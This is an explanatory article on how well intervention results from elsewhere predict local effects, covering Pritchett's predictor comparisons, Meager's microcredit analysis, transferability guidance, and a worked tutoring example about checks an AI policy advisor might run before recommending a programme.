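The agent sees some information and makes a decision, and a score called utility measures how good the result is. Regret is how far the agent's expected utility falls below that of the best possible decision. If its regret is at most δ after every change in a large family, someone could reconstruct the causal diagram behind the utility, apart from some weak links, and estimate its probabilities just by observing the agent's decisions under all those changes. The error in each probability is at most γ(δ), which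 is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

If tutoring must add 3 points to be worthwhile for the council, a perfect advisor recommends it when more than 37.5% of a town's tutors are trained and advises against it when fewer are. An observer who varied the share of trained tutors and saw the advice change at 37.5% could calculate that training is worth 3 / 0.375 = 8 points. The proof relies on finding such switching points across many combinations of changes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that an agent must first know what affects the utility, then what affects those causes, and so on back through the chain.

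The theorem has demanding conditions:

1. The agent must do well after changes to any variable in the environment, and any random mixture of such changes.
2. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
3. The decision itself must not change the environment in ways that affect the utility.
4. The environment must not be one of a few finely balanced exceptions, for example one where a variable changes how widely results vary but never their average.

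The agent also receives a description of each change, though an agent that manages without one is covered too.

The third condition excludes most policy decisions, because policies are meant to change outcomes, as tutoring is meant to change how well children read. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the result that doesn't need this condition. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. If such an agent reliably achieves goals that take several steps, its decisions contain an accurate model of what each action leads to, and longer goals require a more accurate model. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model.

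An agent also needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new places. In a familiar town, it can plan well if it knows that two things occur together, but when the town changes, it may also need to know which causes the other. Two papers relax further assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of their environment, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) covers agents that must learn from experience which situation they are in.

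This doesn't show that a system which retrieves documents has a causal model. The theorem assumes an agent that already decides well after all those changes, and the published tests of ImpactAI and AVA don't measure whether either system does. An advisor could retrieve the right studies and cite them perfectly while recommending tutoring to every town. In a town without trained tutors, that advice would waste the whole cost of the programme, so the advisor's regret there would be high and the theorem wouldn't apply to that advisor.

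The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce the necessary model. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. The council has this problem, because the data are the same whether tutoring would add 8 points or none.

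## How well results from elsewhere predict local effects

Researchers can test how well results transfer by using them to predict an intervention's effect in a place where that effect is already known, then measuring the error. When Allcott did this for Opower's letters, the predictions were too high by a third to a half. But a council has to act on some estimate, so it also needs to know whether anything else would predict better.

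One alternative is evidence from the town itself. Suppose some families there already pay for tutoring, and their children score 4 points higher than other children with similar backgrounds. This estimate is observational, so keen parents may account for some of the 4 points. The archive has a pooled average gain of 7.5 points from trials elsewhere. Suppose the researchers in those towns also compared families who had and hadn't paid for tutoring, and found that this comparison overstated the true gain by 3 points on average.

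The council could then predict a gain of 7.5 points (the average from elsewhere), 4 points (its own estimate) or 4 − 3 = 1 point (its own estimate, corrected for the usual bias). If tutoring has to add 3 points to justify its cost, only the corrected estimate is too low.

### Three ways to predict a country's effect

In *"Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence" is Bad Advice* (2023), the development economist Lant Pritchett compared these three predictors across countries. He likens the problem to choosing trousers for a group of men who exaggerate their height. If their heights vary by about three inches and they exaggerate by only one or two, believing them works better than giving everyone the average man's size, and subtracting the usual exaggeration may work even better.

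For each country, let T be the true effect, L the local observational estimate and B the bias in that estimate, so that

L = T + B

A bar marks an average across N countries. The typical error of each predictor, calculated as for the vaccination forecasts, is:

average from elsewhere: √(Σ(T − T̄)² / N)

local estimate: √(Σ(T − L)² / N)

corrected local estimate: √(Σ(T − (L − B̄))² / N)

The average's error is therefore the standard deviation of the true effects, which is large when effects differ a lot between countries. The corrected estimate's error is the standard deviation of the bias, which is large when the bias differs a lot between countries. The uncorrected estimate's error is √(B̄² + the variance of the bias).

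Pritchett's first dataset covers workers who moved to the United States from 42 countries without having finished high school. The effect is the ratio of their American wage to what they would earn at home, adjusted for prices. It averages 4.87 but ranges from 1.67 for Morocco to 16.37 for Yemen. The local estimates, which compare migrants with people of the same age, sex and schooling at home, average 5.71.

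The second dataset measures how much private schools raise mathematics scores. The effects average 0.22 standard deviations, and the local estimates average 0.38. The manuscript lists 29 countries, but Chile and Honduras each appear twice. *What to Do When the Evidence Wasn't Made for Your Country* (Brien, 2026), a later summary of the research, gives the number of countries as 32 without explaining the difference.

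| Error in predicting each country's effect | Average of all countries | Local estimate | Corrected local estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, typical error | 3.26 | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| Wages, average absolute error | 2.21 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Private schooling, typical error | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Private schooling, average absolute error | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

For wages, the average from elsewhere is clearly the worse predictor. Yemen, Nigeria and Egypt account for about two-thirds of its squared error, but it also has a higher average absolute error, a measure that gives such outliers less weight.

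The schooling result is weaker. Morocco alone accounts for half of the average's squared error, and without it the average predicts slightly better than the uncorrected local estimate. An earlier version, Pritchett (2021), put the average's error at three times the local estimate's, but in the 2023 figures it is about a third larger. The published version, Pritchett (2024), still concludes that local estimates predicted better in both datasets.

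### What Tonga implies for Guatemala

Pritchett also objects to the phrase "rely on the rigorous evidence", because the same trial can support two opposite conclusions. More Tongan workers once applied for New Zealand visas than there were places, so New Zealand chose among them at random. Researchers could therefore measure the true effect of moving, which multiplied wages by 3.63. An ordinary comparison of migrants with people who stayed in Tonga gave 4.83, a bias of 1.2.

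Suppose this is the only trial available, and officials in Guatemala have a local estimate of 3.2 for moving to the United States. They should raise their estimate to 3.63 if they assume the effect is the same everywhere, but lower it to 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.0 if they assume the bias is the same everywhere. For Bangladesh, where the local estimate is 5.5, the two assumptions give 3.63 and 4.3.

The two assumptions can't both hold, because local estimates differ between countries and each estimate (L) is the sum of the true effect (T) and bias (B). If the true effect never varied, bias would have to account for all the differences. Taking the average of 4.87 as the true effect everywhere would imply that in 22 of the 42 countries, migrants were less capable than similar people who stayed. Pritchett finds this very odd, since migrants tend to do better on the characteristics that are recorded.

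But one trial is also a poor basis for correcting a local estimate. In the wage figures, the standard deviation is 3.30 for the true effects and 1.50 for the biases. If officials borrowed the true effect from one other country chosen at random, their typical error would be 3.30 × √2 = 4.7. If they instead used that country's bias to correct their own estimate, the error would be 1.50 × √2 = 2.1, which is still worse than the 1.70 they would get by leaving their estimate alone. They would need trials from about four countries before the correction helped. In Pritchett's table the correction is certain to help, because he calculates the average bias from the same countries he then predicts.

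### Whether the comparison favours local data

The test has a more serious weakness, which is that Pritchett's "true" effects don't come from trials. Few interventions have trials in dozens of countries, so he uses a method by the economist Emily Oster that estimates the effect from the same local data. It looks at how much the estimate changes when researchers adjust for recorded characteristics, and assumes that unrecorded ones would push it further in the same direction:

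T = L − (raw difference − L) × (Rmax − R₁) / (R₁ − R₀)

R₀ and R₁ are the shares of the variation in outcomes that the analysis accounts for before and after the adjustment. Rmax is the share it would account for if it also included the unrecorded characteristics, which Pritchett sets at 1.3 × R₁. Suppose tutored children score 9 points higher than others before adjustment and 6 points higher after it, and the share accounted for rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Rmax is then 0.65, and the "true" effect is 6 − 3 × 0.15 / 0.3 = 4.5 points.

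Because T is calculated from L, an error in a country's survey usually moves both in the same direction. This makes the local estimate look accurate and the average from elsewhere look wrong, even though the effect that the average missed may not be real.

Honduras and Chile, which each appear twice in the schooling data, show how much this could matter. One Honduran dataset gives a local estimate of 0.31 and a true effect of 0.09, and the other gives 0.64 and 0.46. Pritchett scores each local estimate against the effect from its own dataset, so the errors are 0.22 and 0.18. If the 0.64 were used to predict the other dataset's 0.09, the error would be 0.55. Swapping the datasets this way for both countries gives the local estimates a typical error of 0.34, twice the 0.17 of the average from elsewhere. This reverses the ranking, but it rests on only two countries, and the datasets may differ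 in their tests and pupils.

The method also assumes that recorded and unrecorded characteristics are related in the same way in every country. If that relation varies, the bias varies too, and the corrected estimate would be less accurate than it appears.

However, Pritchett treats Oster's figures as lower bounds on the true effects. If the true effects are higher, many of them are closer to the local estimates than the errors he calculates suggest.

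### Microcredit and the problem of noise

*Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) avoids the main problem in its test on microcredit by taking the true effects from randomised trials in six countries. The local estimates come from analysing data from the same trials as if there had been no randomisation.

According to Pritchett's own later account, local estimates always predicted effects on business profits better than the average from the other trials did. For household spending, local estimates were better when only a few trials were available, but the average was slightly better when it included all of them. Pritchett and Sandefur conclude that the advantage of local evidence shrinks as trials accumulate, though it may not reverse.

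Pritchett nevertheless ends his 2023 manuscript by declaring the score 3–0 against the average, counting microcredit as a win for local estimates. Brien goes further, writing that the average "has never won" a published comparison, but the result for household spending contradicts this. Brien also counts microcredit as a win for corrected local estimates, but Pritchett reports only uncorrected estimates from that study.

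Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, reanalysed the household data from those six trials and a seventh. Meager used a Bayesian version of the random-effects model, the kind behind ImpactAI's averages, to separate chance from real differences between places. For each trial, the share of variation due to chance is

ω = s² / (s² + τ²)

where s is the trial's standard error and τ² the variance of the true effect between places. In the four invented tutoring trials, s² is 6.25 and τ² is 18.75, so ω is 25%.

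For microcredit, Meager puts the share at about 60%, which means that most of the apparent disagreement between countries was noise. But that figure averages six outcomes and three measures. The formula above, the most direct of the three measures, gives 50% for profits, revenues, business spending and consumption, 30% for durable goods and 20% for "temptation goods" such as cigarettes.

Meager argues that Pritchett and Sandefur saw more variation because they analysed each trial separately, which leaves the noise in the estimates. This shows that the countries differed less than the published results suggest. Pritchett and Sandefur may still be right about which predictor was most accurate, since noise in the trial results inflates the measured error of every predictor.

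The remaining differences still matter. The average effect on profits was about 7 dollars per household every two weeks, against average profits of about 95 dollars without the extra access to credit. For the next comparable place, Meager's model gives a 50% chance that the effect is between 0 and 11 dollars, and a 25% chance that profits fall. VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* (2019), Meager's summary for a general audience, concludes that "the worst fears" about applying these trials elsewhere seem unfounded. A lender could accept that conclusion and still worry about the 25% chance of reducing profits.

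The average effect of microcredit was much more dependable for households that had no business before the loans became available. The effect on their profits was almost exactly zero in every country with data. Households that already had a business gained more on average, but their results varied widely. A government that hopes microcredit will turn people without businesses into successful entrepreneurs therefore has good reason to expect disappointment, even if nobody has run a trial in its country.

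These forecasts apply only to places exchangeable with the seven in the trials, meaning nobody has prior reason to expect a larger or smaller effect there. Meager leaves that judgement to local policymakers.

### Choosing which places to learn from

People often have a reason to expect a different local effect. Pritchett shows that workers gain more from emigrating when their home economy is less productive, and that private schools have a larger advantage where public school pupils do badly. Public school results account for about 30% of the variation in the private school advantage. Adjusting the average for these results would reduce its typical error from 0.24 to about 0.20, close to the local estimate's 0.18.

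To test such adjustments properly, researchers need the same experiment in many places. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018) used a natural experiment in *From Local to Global*. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, and in most countries the sex of each child is close to random. They used census records to measure this effect in 142 samples, each from one country in one year, covering 61 countries since 1960. On average, having two children of the same sex raised the chance of having a third by about 4 percentage points, but results for individual samples ranged from slightly below zero to about 15.

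They treated each sample in turn as the target and predicted its effect from all the others, using four sets of information:

1. Nothing about the target.
2. Characteristics of individual women, such as age and education.
3. Characteristics of the country, such as income per person and the share of women in work.
4. Both kinds of characteristics.

Adjusting for individual characteristics reduced the error somewhat, and adjusting for country characteristics reduced it much more. For a second outcome, whether the mother had a job, only country characteristics helped. This matters for the transport formulas because analysts often reweight only by individual characteristics. Even an advisor who adjusted perfectly for the ages and incomes of a town's pupils could miss differences in its schools that change the intervention's effect.

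Dehejia and colleagues then imitated a policymaker who has only past evidence, by predicting each effect from earlier censuses. The result from the single earlier sample that was most comparable, according to their model, predicted the effect much better than the average of all earlier samples. IGC, a research centre on economic growth, notes in an article about the study that the average's error didn't shrink to zero even as data accumulated.

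For the number of children, using the result from the nearest other country worked about as well as using the model, which gives some support to the OECD toolkit's preference for examples from the user's region. But nearby countries may have predicted well because their economies were similar, as IGC suggests. Results from a neighbouring country also often predicted better than the same country's own previous census, which was usually at least ten years old. Similarly, a town's old tutoring trial might predict less well than a recent one in a neighbouring town.

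These results come from unusually good conditions. Every sample measured the same "intervention" and the same outcomes, whereas tutoring programmes may have little in common except the name. The model was also unreliable until it had about 54 samples, far more than most interventions will have. Even then, its average error in a given year was as high as 3 percentage points, which is large compared with an average effect of 4 points.

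Results vary more for other interventions. Eva Vivalt collected evaluations of many kinds of development programme, and Pritchett cites the "massive variability" her 2020 paper found both between and within studies. Dehejia and colleagues summarise an earlier version, in which government-run programmes tended to do worse than those run by charities and other non-governmental organisations. Knowing who ran a programme, where, and what type of intervention and outcome it involved helped only modestly to predict its effect. Meager found less variation for microcredit than Vivalt did, perhaps because Vivalt included observational studies.

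### The 2026 debate

In 2026 the argument spread to blogs and podcasts. Brien advises ministers to ask, when a recommendation is based on an international average, whether the effect depends on local conditions, whether their country has its own evidence, and whether anyone has measured the bias in that evidence. If nobody has, Brien would commission a study of the bias before another review of trials. Brien argues that one such study would improve every existing local estimate in the same sector.

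That is sensible if the bias is similar across programmes, but the bias may vary. Pritchett finds that the bias in the wage estimates tends to be larger for countries further from the United States, perhaps because only people who expect to gain a lot will pay for a long move. In the schooling data, the overall effect of selection is larger in more unequal countries. An average bias can be wrong for a particular place for the same reasons that an average effect can.

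Brien also reports that Meager argued on a podcast that year that decision-makers need to know whether their own system can deliver a programme, more than whether it works on average. This is compatible with Meager's defence of the microcredit trials. Even if results are similar in seven countries where lenders ran the programme competently, a government may learn little from them about what its own staff would achieve.

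People also disagree about how much money and attention trials deserve. Moss (2026), in *More evidence won't save development*, argues that development needs a new political coalition more than it needs further studies. Karlan replies in *More evidence won't save development, but it will help the poor* that trials made up only about 25% of published research papers in development economics from 2021 to 2025. 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations, criticises both for treating the question as a choice between two sides, and asks what to do about questions that trials can't answer. This dispute helps explain why people quote Pritchett's results so confidently, but it doesn't settle which estimate a council should use.

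### When to start from the average

A council with some local evidence can compare its likely error with that of the results from elsewhere. For a new town, the average of the four tutoring trials has a typical error of 5 points, the figure used to calculate its prediction interval. If local comparisons overstate the gain by 3 points on average, and this bias has a standard deviation of 2 points, the local estimate has a typical error of √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 points before allowing for chance, so it is the better guide. If the bias averaged 6 points and nobody had measured it, the council would do better with the average from elsewhere.

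It can also combine the two. Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, write the mixture as

estimate = α × result from elsewhere + (1 − α) × local estimate

where α is the weight on the outside evidence. In the wage data, giving the average about one-sixth of the weight and the corrected local estimate the rest would reduce the typical error from 1.48 to about 1.36. Pritchett objects that the weight isn't itself "rigorous", and that by changing it an analyst could justify any figure for Belize between 1.80 and 4.87. This is a good reason to derive the weight from measured errors and to publish it with the estimate. An advisor like ImpactAI can't do this from its archive alone, because the archive contains only trials and the Bank's software extracts their experimental results, not the biased comparisons that researchers could make with the same data.

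Without local evidence, the average is a reasonable starting point, and even Brien accepts this for new interventions. The council is in this position because no child in its town has had tutoring. It can start with 7.5 points, provided it also sees the prediction interval and has no reason to think its town is unusual. Once someone phones the schools and learns whether the tutors are trained, the council has such a reason, and it should then use only the trials from towns like its own.

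## Checks before a recommendation reaches a decision-maker

An advisor should find out about the council's tutors, or ask, before it recommends anything, because the information comes too late once the council has signed a contract. Several organisations have published guidance, mainly for researchers and officials, on judging whether an intervention will work in a new place. An AI advisor could follow much of it.

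### What published guidance covers

In 2013, Rwanda's president asked J-PAL which results from elsewhere in Africa his country could use. One candidate was a Kenyan programme that showed schoolchildren a 10-minute video and statistics on how much more common HIV was among older men. In a randomised trial, it had cut the number of teenage girls who became pregnant by older men by more than 60%. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Generalizability Puzzle* explains how J-PAL assesses such a transfer, using four questions:

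1. What is the theory behind the programme, step by step?
2. Do local conditions allow the theory to apply?
3. How strong is the evidence that people will change their behaviour in the way the theory requires?
4. Can local organisations carry out the programme well?

The Kenyan programme could work only if girls didn't already know that older men were more likely to have HIV. J-PAL and the Rwanda Biomedical Center spent two weeks surveying teenagers and found that most girls already knew this. But students greatly overestimated how common HIV was. 42% of them thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had it, while the actual rate among Rwandan men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7%, compared with 28% in the Kenyan district. Accurate statistics might have reassured girls and led to more unprotected sex. J-PAL advised against the programme without asking the last two questions, though it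 accepts that the programme might have worked.

In *The TRANSFER Approach for assessing the transferability of systematic review findings*, Munthe-Kaas, Nøkleby and colleagues (2020) propose that reviewers spend two to three hours with the officials who want the review before anyone reviews the evidence. Together they choose three to five factors that might change the result. The reviewers then record each factor for every study and grade their concern about it as none, minor, moderate or serious. For a review of housing programmes for homeless people in Norway, officials and experts chose how long people had been homeless, the quality of existing services, and the climate.

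Studies often don't report the chosen factors. When this happened in a review of online couples therapy, the reviewers compared national statistics on digital skills instead. Limiting the check to three to five factors keeps the work manageable, but it could leave out one that matters, such as tutor training.

*Adapting interventions to new contexts* (Moore, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) presents the ADAPT guidance, with a checklist, for teams that expect to change an intervention to suit a new place. The researchers warn that many differences between places are irrelevant. A school smoking-prevention programme tested in England and Wales ran into difficulties in Scotland, where far fewer pupils smoked by then. Colombia looks less like England than Scotland does, but it may be a better match for the programme because many of its pupils smoke.

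Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain evidence is. They can lower the rating if the studies differ from the question at hand in ways likely to change the effect. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) write in *Core GRADE 5* that differences between patients seldom justify a lower rating, because relative effects are usually similar across populations. Differences in the skill of the people who deliver an intervention are a stronger reason, and so is a poor description of the intervention. For example, published descriptions of rehabilitation programmes tested in heart patients were so poor that the programmes clinics ran differed substantially from the ones tested.

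A reviewer using GRADE would therefore have grounds to doubt the tutoring result. But a lower rating doesn't change the estimate, and reading "10 points, low certainty" wouldn't prompt the council to ask about its tutors.

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of Cochrane and three other organisations that review evidence, says that human authors are responsible for any review that uses AI. They should report which tool they used, for what, and why they trust it. The statement also calls on developers to publish test results and known limitations. These standards don't cover whether an intervention suits a new place, so an advisor could meet them all and still send an accurate summary of tutoring trials to a town without trained tutors.

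### Seven checks in order

The guidance above doesn't cover everything that can go wrong between finding a study and advising a decision-maker, so the table combines it with checks drawn from the evidence on missing failures, transport formulas and local data. These added checks are marked "inferred". The costs are rough estimates.

| Check | What the advisor must produce | Who can verify it | Cost | What can still go wrong | Basis |
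|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count attempts | Known successes, failures and trials with no published result | A researcher who can search trial registries | Hours to days | Nobody tried the programme in places where it would have failed | Inferred |
| Describe the intervention and its source | Who delivered what, to whom, how often, and compared with what | Someone who worked on the original programme | Hours, or longer if reports are vague | Nobody wrote down a condition that mattered | ADAPT and GRADE |
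| List support factors | Each factor marked present, absent or unknown in the target | People who work in the target | A phone call to a few weeks | Nobody thought of the factor that is missing | J-PAL, TRANSFER and ADAPT |
| State what is assumed equal | A list of mechanisms assumed to be the same in both places | A researcher and local staff together | One meeting | Everyone shares the same wrong assumption | Inferred |
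| Reweight or give bounds | An estimate or range for the target, with its assumptions | A statistician | Days, if the source results are broken down by group | An unmeasured difference changes the effect | Inferred |
| Compare with local data | Local conditions, any local estimate and its likely bias | An analyst who knows the local records | Days to months | The bias is unusual in this place | J-PAL for conditions, otherwise inferred |
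| Decide | A recommendation, a pilot or an abstention, and what would change it | The decision-maker | Little, unless it leads to a pilot | An earlier figure is wrong | ADAPT, but the break-even test is inferred |

The order matters because each check relies on earlier ones. Nobody can list what tutoring needs before knowing what kind of tutoring the trials tested, and a statistician can't reweight results without deciding which mechanisms are the same. An advisor can also stop before calculating a range if the town lacks something tutoring can't work without.

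A second reader helps when counting attempts. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person screening abstracts alone has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and suggest using AI as the second reviewer. If the AI had the same risk and its mistakes were unrelated to the person's, both would miss a given study only 1.7% of the time. In practice, both could easily miss the same obscure report of a failed programme.

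An advisor can draft all seven items, but somebody else should verify them, preferably somebody with nothing to gain. In *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials*, Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues (2025) warn that evaluators inside the agency that runs a programme may favour keeping it even when it achieves little. Moore and colleagues similarly note that an intervention's developers know best how it works but may have a financial interest in its spread.

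The advisor has to be able to enter "unknown" in the list of support factors. If it must choose between "present" and "absent", it will have to guess about the tutors, and the council won't be able to tell that the entry is a guess.

### Working through the tutoring decision

Suppose the council has now costed the programme and finds that tutoring must add more than 4 points to be worthwhile, instead of the 3 assumed earlier. The gain will be 8 points if the town's tutors are trained and 0 if they aren't. If p is the chance that they are trained, tutoring is worth its cost when

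p × 8 + (1 − p) × 0 > 4

so p must be more than one half.

An advisor's estimate of p can change greatly if it leaves out failed attempts. Of the 100 invented towns that tried tutoring, 26 reported success, and 18 of those had trained tutors. An advisor that saw only the successes might put p at 18/26, or 69%, expect a gain of 5.5 points, and recommend tutoring. Across all 100 towns, only 20% had trained tutors, so the expected gain is 1.6 points and the advisor would no longer recommend tutoring.

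But the council can find out whether its own gain would be 8 points or nothing, so an expected gain of 1.6 points isn't a good reason to reject tutoring. If it asks the schools whether the tutors are trained and gets a reliable answer, it can pay for tutoring only when they are, and come out 8 − 4 = 4 points ahead. The table compares this with deciding without asking, in points per pupil after subtracting the 4 points that represent the cost.

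| Chance that the tutors are trained | Best decision without asking | Expected net gain without asking | Expected net gain after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reject | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | Either | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | Adopt | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Asking is most valuable when p is close to the break-even point, because a decision made without asking is most likely to be wrong there. Even when p is 20%, the answer is worth a fifth of the programme's cost, far more than a phone call costs.

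The break-even point can depend on whether the intervention is defined as offering a service or as using it. Guyatt and colleagues discuss a trial that invited people to have a colonoscopy, which can prevent bowel cancer. The invitation cut the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, but many of the people invited never had the test. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a 45% reduction for those who had it, though with a greater risk of bias. A patient deciding whether to have the test needs the 45% figure, while a government deciding whether to send invitations needs the 18% figure. Similarly, if the 8-point gain applies to pupils who attend their lessons and only three-quarters would attend, the average gain per place is 6 points. If the council pays for every place regardless of attendance, p has to exceed 4/6, or 67%.

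The break-even point also rises if the programme can do harm. If untrained tutors confused children and lowered their scores by 2 points, p would have to exceed (4 + 2) / (8 + 2), or 60%.

Munthe-Kaas and colleagues describe a medical case that raised concerns about harm. In 2006, a Cochrane review concluded that doctors should routinely give corticosteroids to women at risk of giving birth too early. A large trial later promoted this treatment in six low- and middle-income countries. Deaths among the smallest newborns didn't fall, and deaths among newborns overall rose. The trial's researchers suspected this was partly because newborns lacked the intensive care that was available at the hospitals in the original trials.

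For the invented town, the advisor writes down the assumption behind the 8 points, which is that similar pupils gain equally from trained tutors in both places. It reports a range of 0 to 8 points until it knows about the town's tutors. It can't estimate the effect from local data because no pupil in the town has had tutoring.

The advisor could then write: "Tutoring would probably add about 8 points if your tutors are trained, and nothing if they aren't. It has to add more than 4 to cover its cost. Only 20 of the 100 towns that tried it had trained tutors. Are yours trained?" Here the advisor abstains but tells the council exactly what information is missing, unlike AVA, which mostly refuses when its library lacks documents.

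If the schools say their tutors are trained, the advisor can recommend tutoring. If not, it can advise against the programme as it stands and work out whether training the tutors first would be worth the extra cost. If only some tutors are trained and the gain rises in proportion to the share who are, more than half must be trained for the advisor to recommend tutoring.

### What a pilot can settle

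Sometimes nobody knows the answer. For example, the town's tutors may all have certificates from a course no one has evaluated. The council could then try tutoring in a few schools, but a small pilot is a poor way to measure the gain.

Scores in the invented towns have a standard deviation of 50 points. If n pupils are randomly assigned to tutoring and n to no tutoring, the standard error of the difference in average scores is 50 × √(2/n). With two classes of 30, that is 12.9 points, which is too large to distinguish a gain of 8 from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 8, the council needs a standard error of no more than 8/2.8, or about 2.9 points. That requires about 610 pupils in each group, or more than 1,200 in total. Adjusting for last year's scores would reduce the total to about 440 if they have a correlation of 0.8 with this year's.

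A small pilot is better at showing whether the town can deliver the programme at all. Moore and colleagues give the example of an Australian weight-management programme for fathers and their children that had done well enough for a British team to adapt it. In the pilot, the British team struggled to recruit families and to find skilled people to run the sessions, and decided not to go ahead without further changes. With a pilot of its own, the council could learn in a few weeks whether tutors are available and pupils turn up.

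A pilot that fails at this stage doesn't show that tutoring can't work. J-PAL makes this distinction for Sierra Leone, where it considered giving parents food when they brought children for vaccination. In a trial in India, lentils and metal plates had helped raise full immunisation from 6% to 39%. If clinics in Sierra Leone can't distribute food, parents might still respond to an incentive that is easier to hand out.

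The council also has to choose the pilot schools. Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, divides the expected squared error into two parts:

(effect in the target − effect at the pilot sites)² + σ²

where σ² is the error due to chance. Adding pupils at the same schools reduces only σ². To reduce the first part, the council needs different schools.

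Suppose the town has four equally large schools, where 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pupils are behind in reading. With trained tutors, pupils who are behind gain 14 points and others gain 6, so a school's average gain is 6 + 8 × its share of pupils behind. The average for the town is 8 points. Apart from chance variation, a pilot would measure an average gain of 7.2 points if the first two schools volunteered, and 8 points if it used the first and last schools. Planners can group similar candidate sites together and choose some from each group, as Tipton proposed in 2013.

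This approach assumes that the full programme will serve the same mix of schools. If the council plans to extend tutoring to other schools, where on average 35% of pupils are behind, the gain there will be 8.8 points, and a pilot in the last two schools would be a better guide. Bouyamourn's method is designed for this situation. Planners specify how much the target is likely to differ from the available sites, and in which direction. An algorithm then picks the sites that minimise the largest possible error within those limits.

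Bouyamourn tested the method on data from the Tennessee class-size experiment and a microcredit trial in Morocco. It predicted effects in altered populations better than existing methods did. But the test favoured the method, because the populations changed in the direction it had been set up for. The method also assumes that effects change gradually with a site's characteristics, and unmeasured characteristics can still cause errors. For example, if the council doesn't know which schools have trained tutors, it can't deliberately choose some schools that have them and some that don't.

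A pilot in typical schools can still give misleading results if a different organisation will run the full programme. In a study published in 2018, Tessa Bold and colleagues tested this in Kenya as the government prepared to hire teachers on short contracts across the country. An international charity employed the extra teacher in some schools and the government did in others, with identical contracts. Test scores rose only in the schools where the charity was the employer. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The researchers found signs that opposition from officials and politicians had delayed the government's programme and changed how people interpreted the contracts. Bouyamourn cites the study as an example of how the quality of institutions can determine whether a result carries over.

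If the charity alone had run the pilot, the results could have been accurate but still a poor prediction of how a government programme would perform. The council should therefore run the pilot with its own staff and the kind of tutors it could hire for every school. A pilot that employed only the town's best tutors would not reveal a shortage like California's.

### The official who reads the recommendation

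This work is wasted if officials ignore it. Michelle Rao studied 128 evaluations of conditional cash transfers in 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries between 2000 and 2015 and, as Brien reports, found no overall relationship between their results and what governments later spent. Some governments may still have used the evidence, for instance to redesign a programme without changing its budget. But developers of an AI advisor can't assume that more accurate estimates will improve decisions.

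Jacobzone and colleagues list several reasons why governments make little use of evaluations. Officials may assume that their programmes already work, lack the skills to use the results, or see no political demand for them. An AI advisor could help with the skills, but it would do little to change officials' assumptions or the lack of political demand.

Officials care whether evidence fits their own country, but they may judge this crudely at first. Munthe-Kaas and colleagues recall officials who wanted to limit a review to Scandinavian studies, although there was no clear evidence that the intervention would work differently elsewhere. More specific questions seem to help. When four Norwegian officials met reviewers to discuss job support for disabled people, they identified differences in education, union culture and the services people already received. All four thought such a meeting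 was worth two or three hours. The group was tiny and its members had agreed to take part, but this suggests that an advisor should ask officials about particular conditions, not just whether the evidence seems relevant.

Officials might also rely on the advisor even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency called automation bias. OECD's *Policy evaluation*, an overview of how governments use AI to assess policies, lists this among the risks but gives no figures. Evidence from medicine is more developed. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, reviews systems that learn to recommend treatments, and notes that automation bias can cause harm even when a model is accurate in isolation. Patients are affected by the joint decision of the clinician and the software, so Zhao recommends recording how the system presents its advice, how long people take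 to respond and when they override it.

Requiring an official to approve each recommendation is therefore a weak safeguard if the official sees only a well-cited summary. One remedy, inferred and untested, is to have the official record the status of each support factor before the advisor shows the expected gain. A council that has already written "unknown" beside "trained tutors" is less likely to treat an expected gain of 8 points as guaranteed.

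Disclosing assumptions also affects who is to blame for a mistake. Brien points out that technical teams choose the method behind a recommendation, while the minister answers for the result. The minister can hardly take responsibility for assumptions those teams didn't disclose.

Developers can test an advisor before anyone relies on it. Zhao describes testing a system first on past data, then in a silent trial, where nobody acts on its recommendations, and finally in a controlled rollout. A policy advisor could go through similar stages. For instance, developers could give it the Tamil Nadu evaluations and the documents on Bangladesh that existed before the nutrition project, then check whether its response raises the question of who buys the family's food. They would also need less famous cases, because this one is probably in a language model's training data.

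A successful advisor could also distort its own archive. In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues warn that when a model's output influences the data used to update it, early biases can reinforce themselves. If an advisor recommended tutoring only to towns with trained tutors, later reports would come almost entirely from those towns. Nearly all would describe successes, and a future advisor might conclude that tutoring works everywhere. To prevent this, advisors should record each town where they advised against tutoring and why.

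### When checking costs too much

The strongest argument against a long list of checks is that children go without tutoring while the council completes them. Moore and colleagues recommend weighing the value of new information against what is lost by waiting for it, and the tutoring example shows how.

Suppose the programme would last five years and a pilot would take up the first. If the council adopts tutoring immediately and can't cancel, its expected total net gain is 5 × (8p − 4) points per pupil. If it runs a pilot first, it loses a year but then pays only for a programme that works, so the expected gain is 4 × 4p. This ignores the cost of the pilot and assumes its result is always right. Even so, adopting immediately is better when p is above 5/6, or about 83%.

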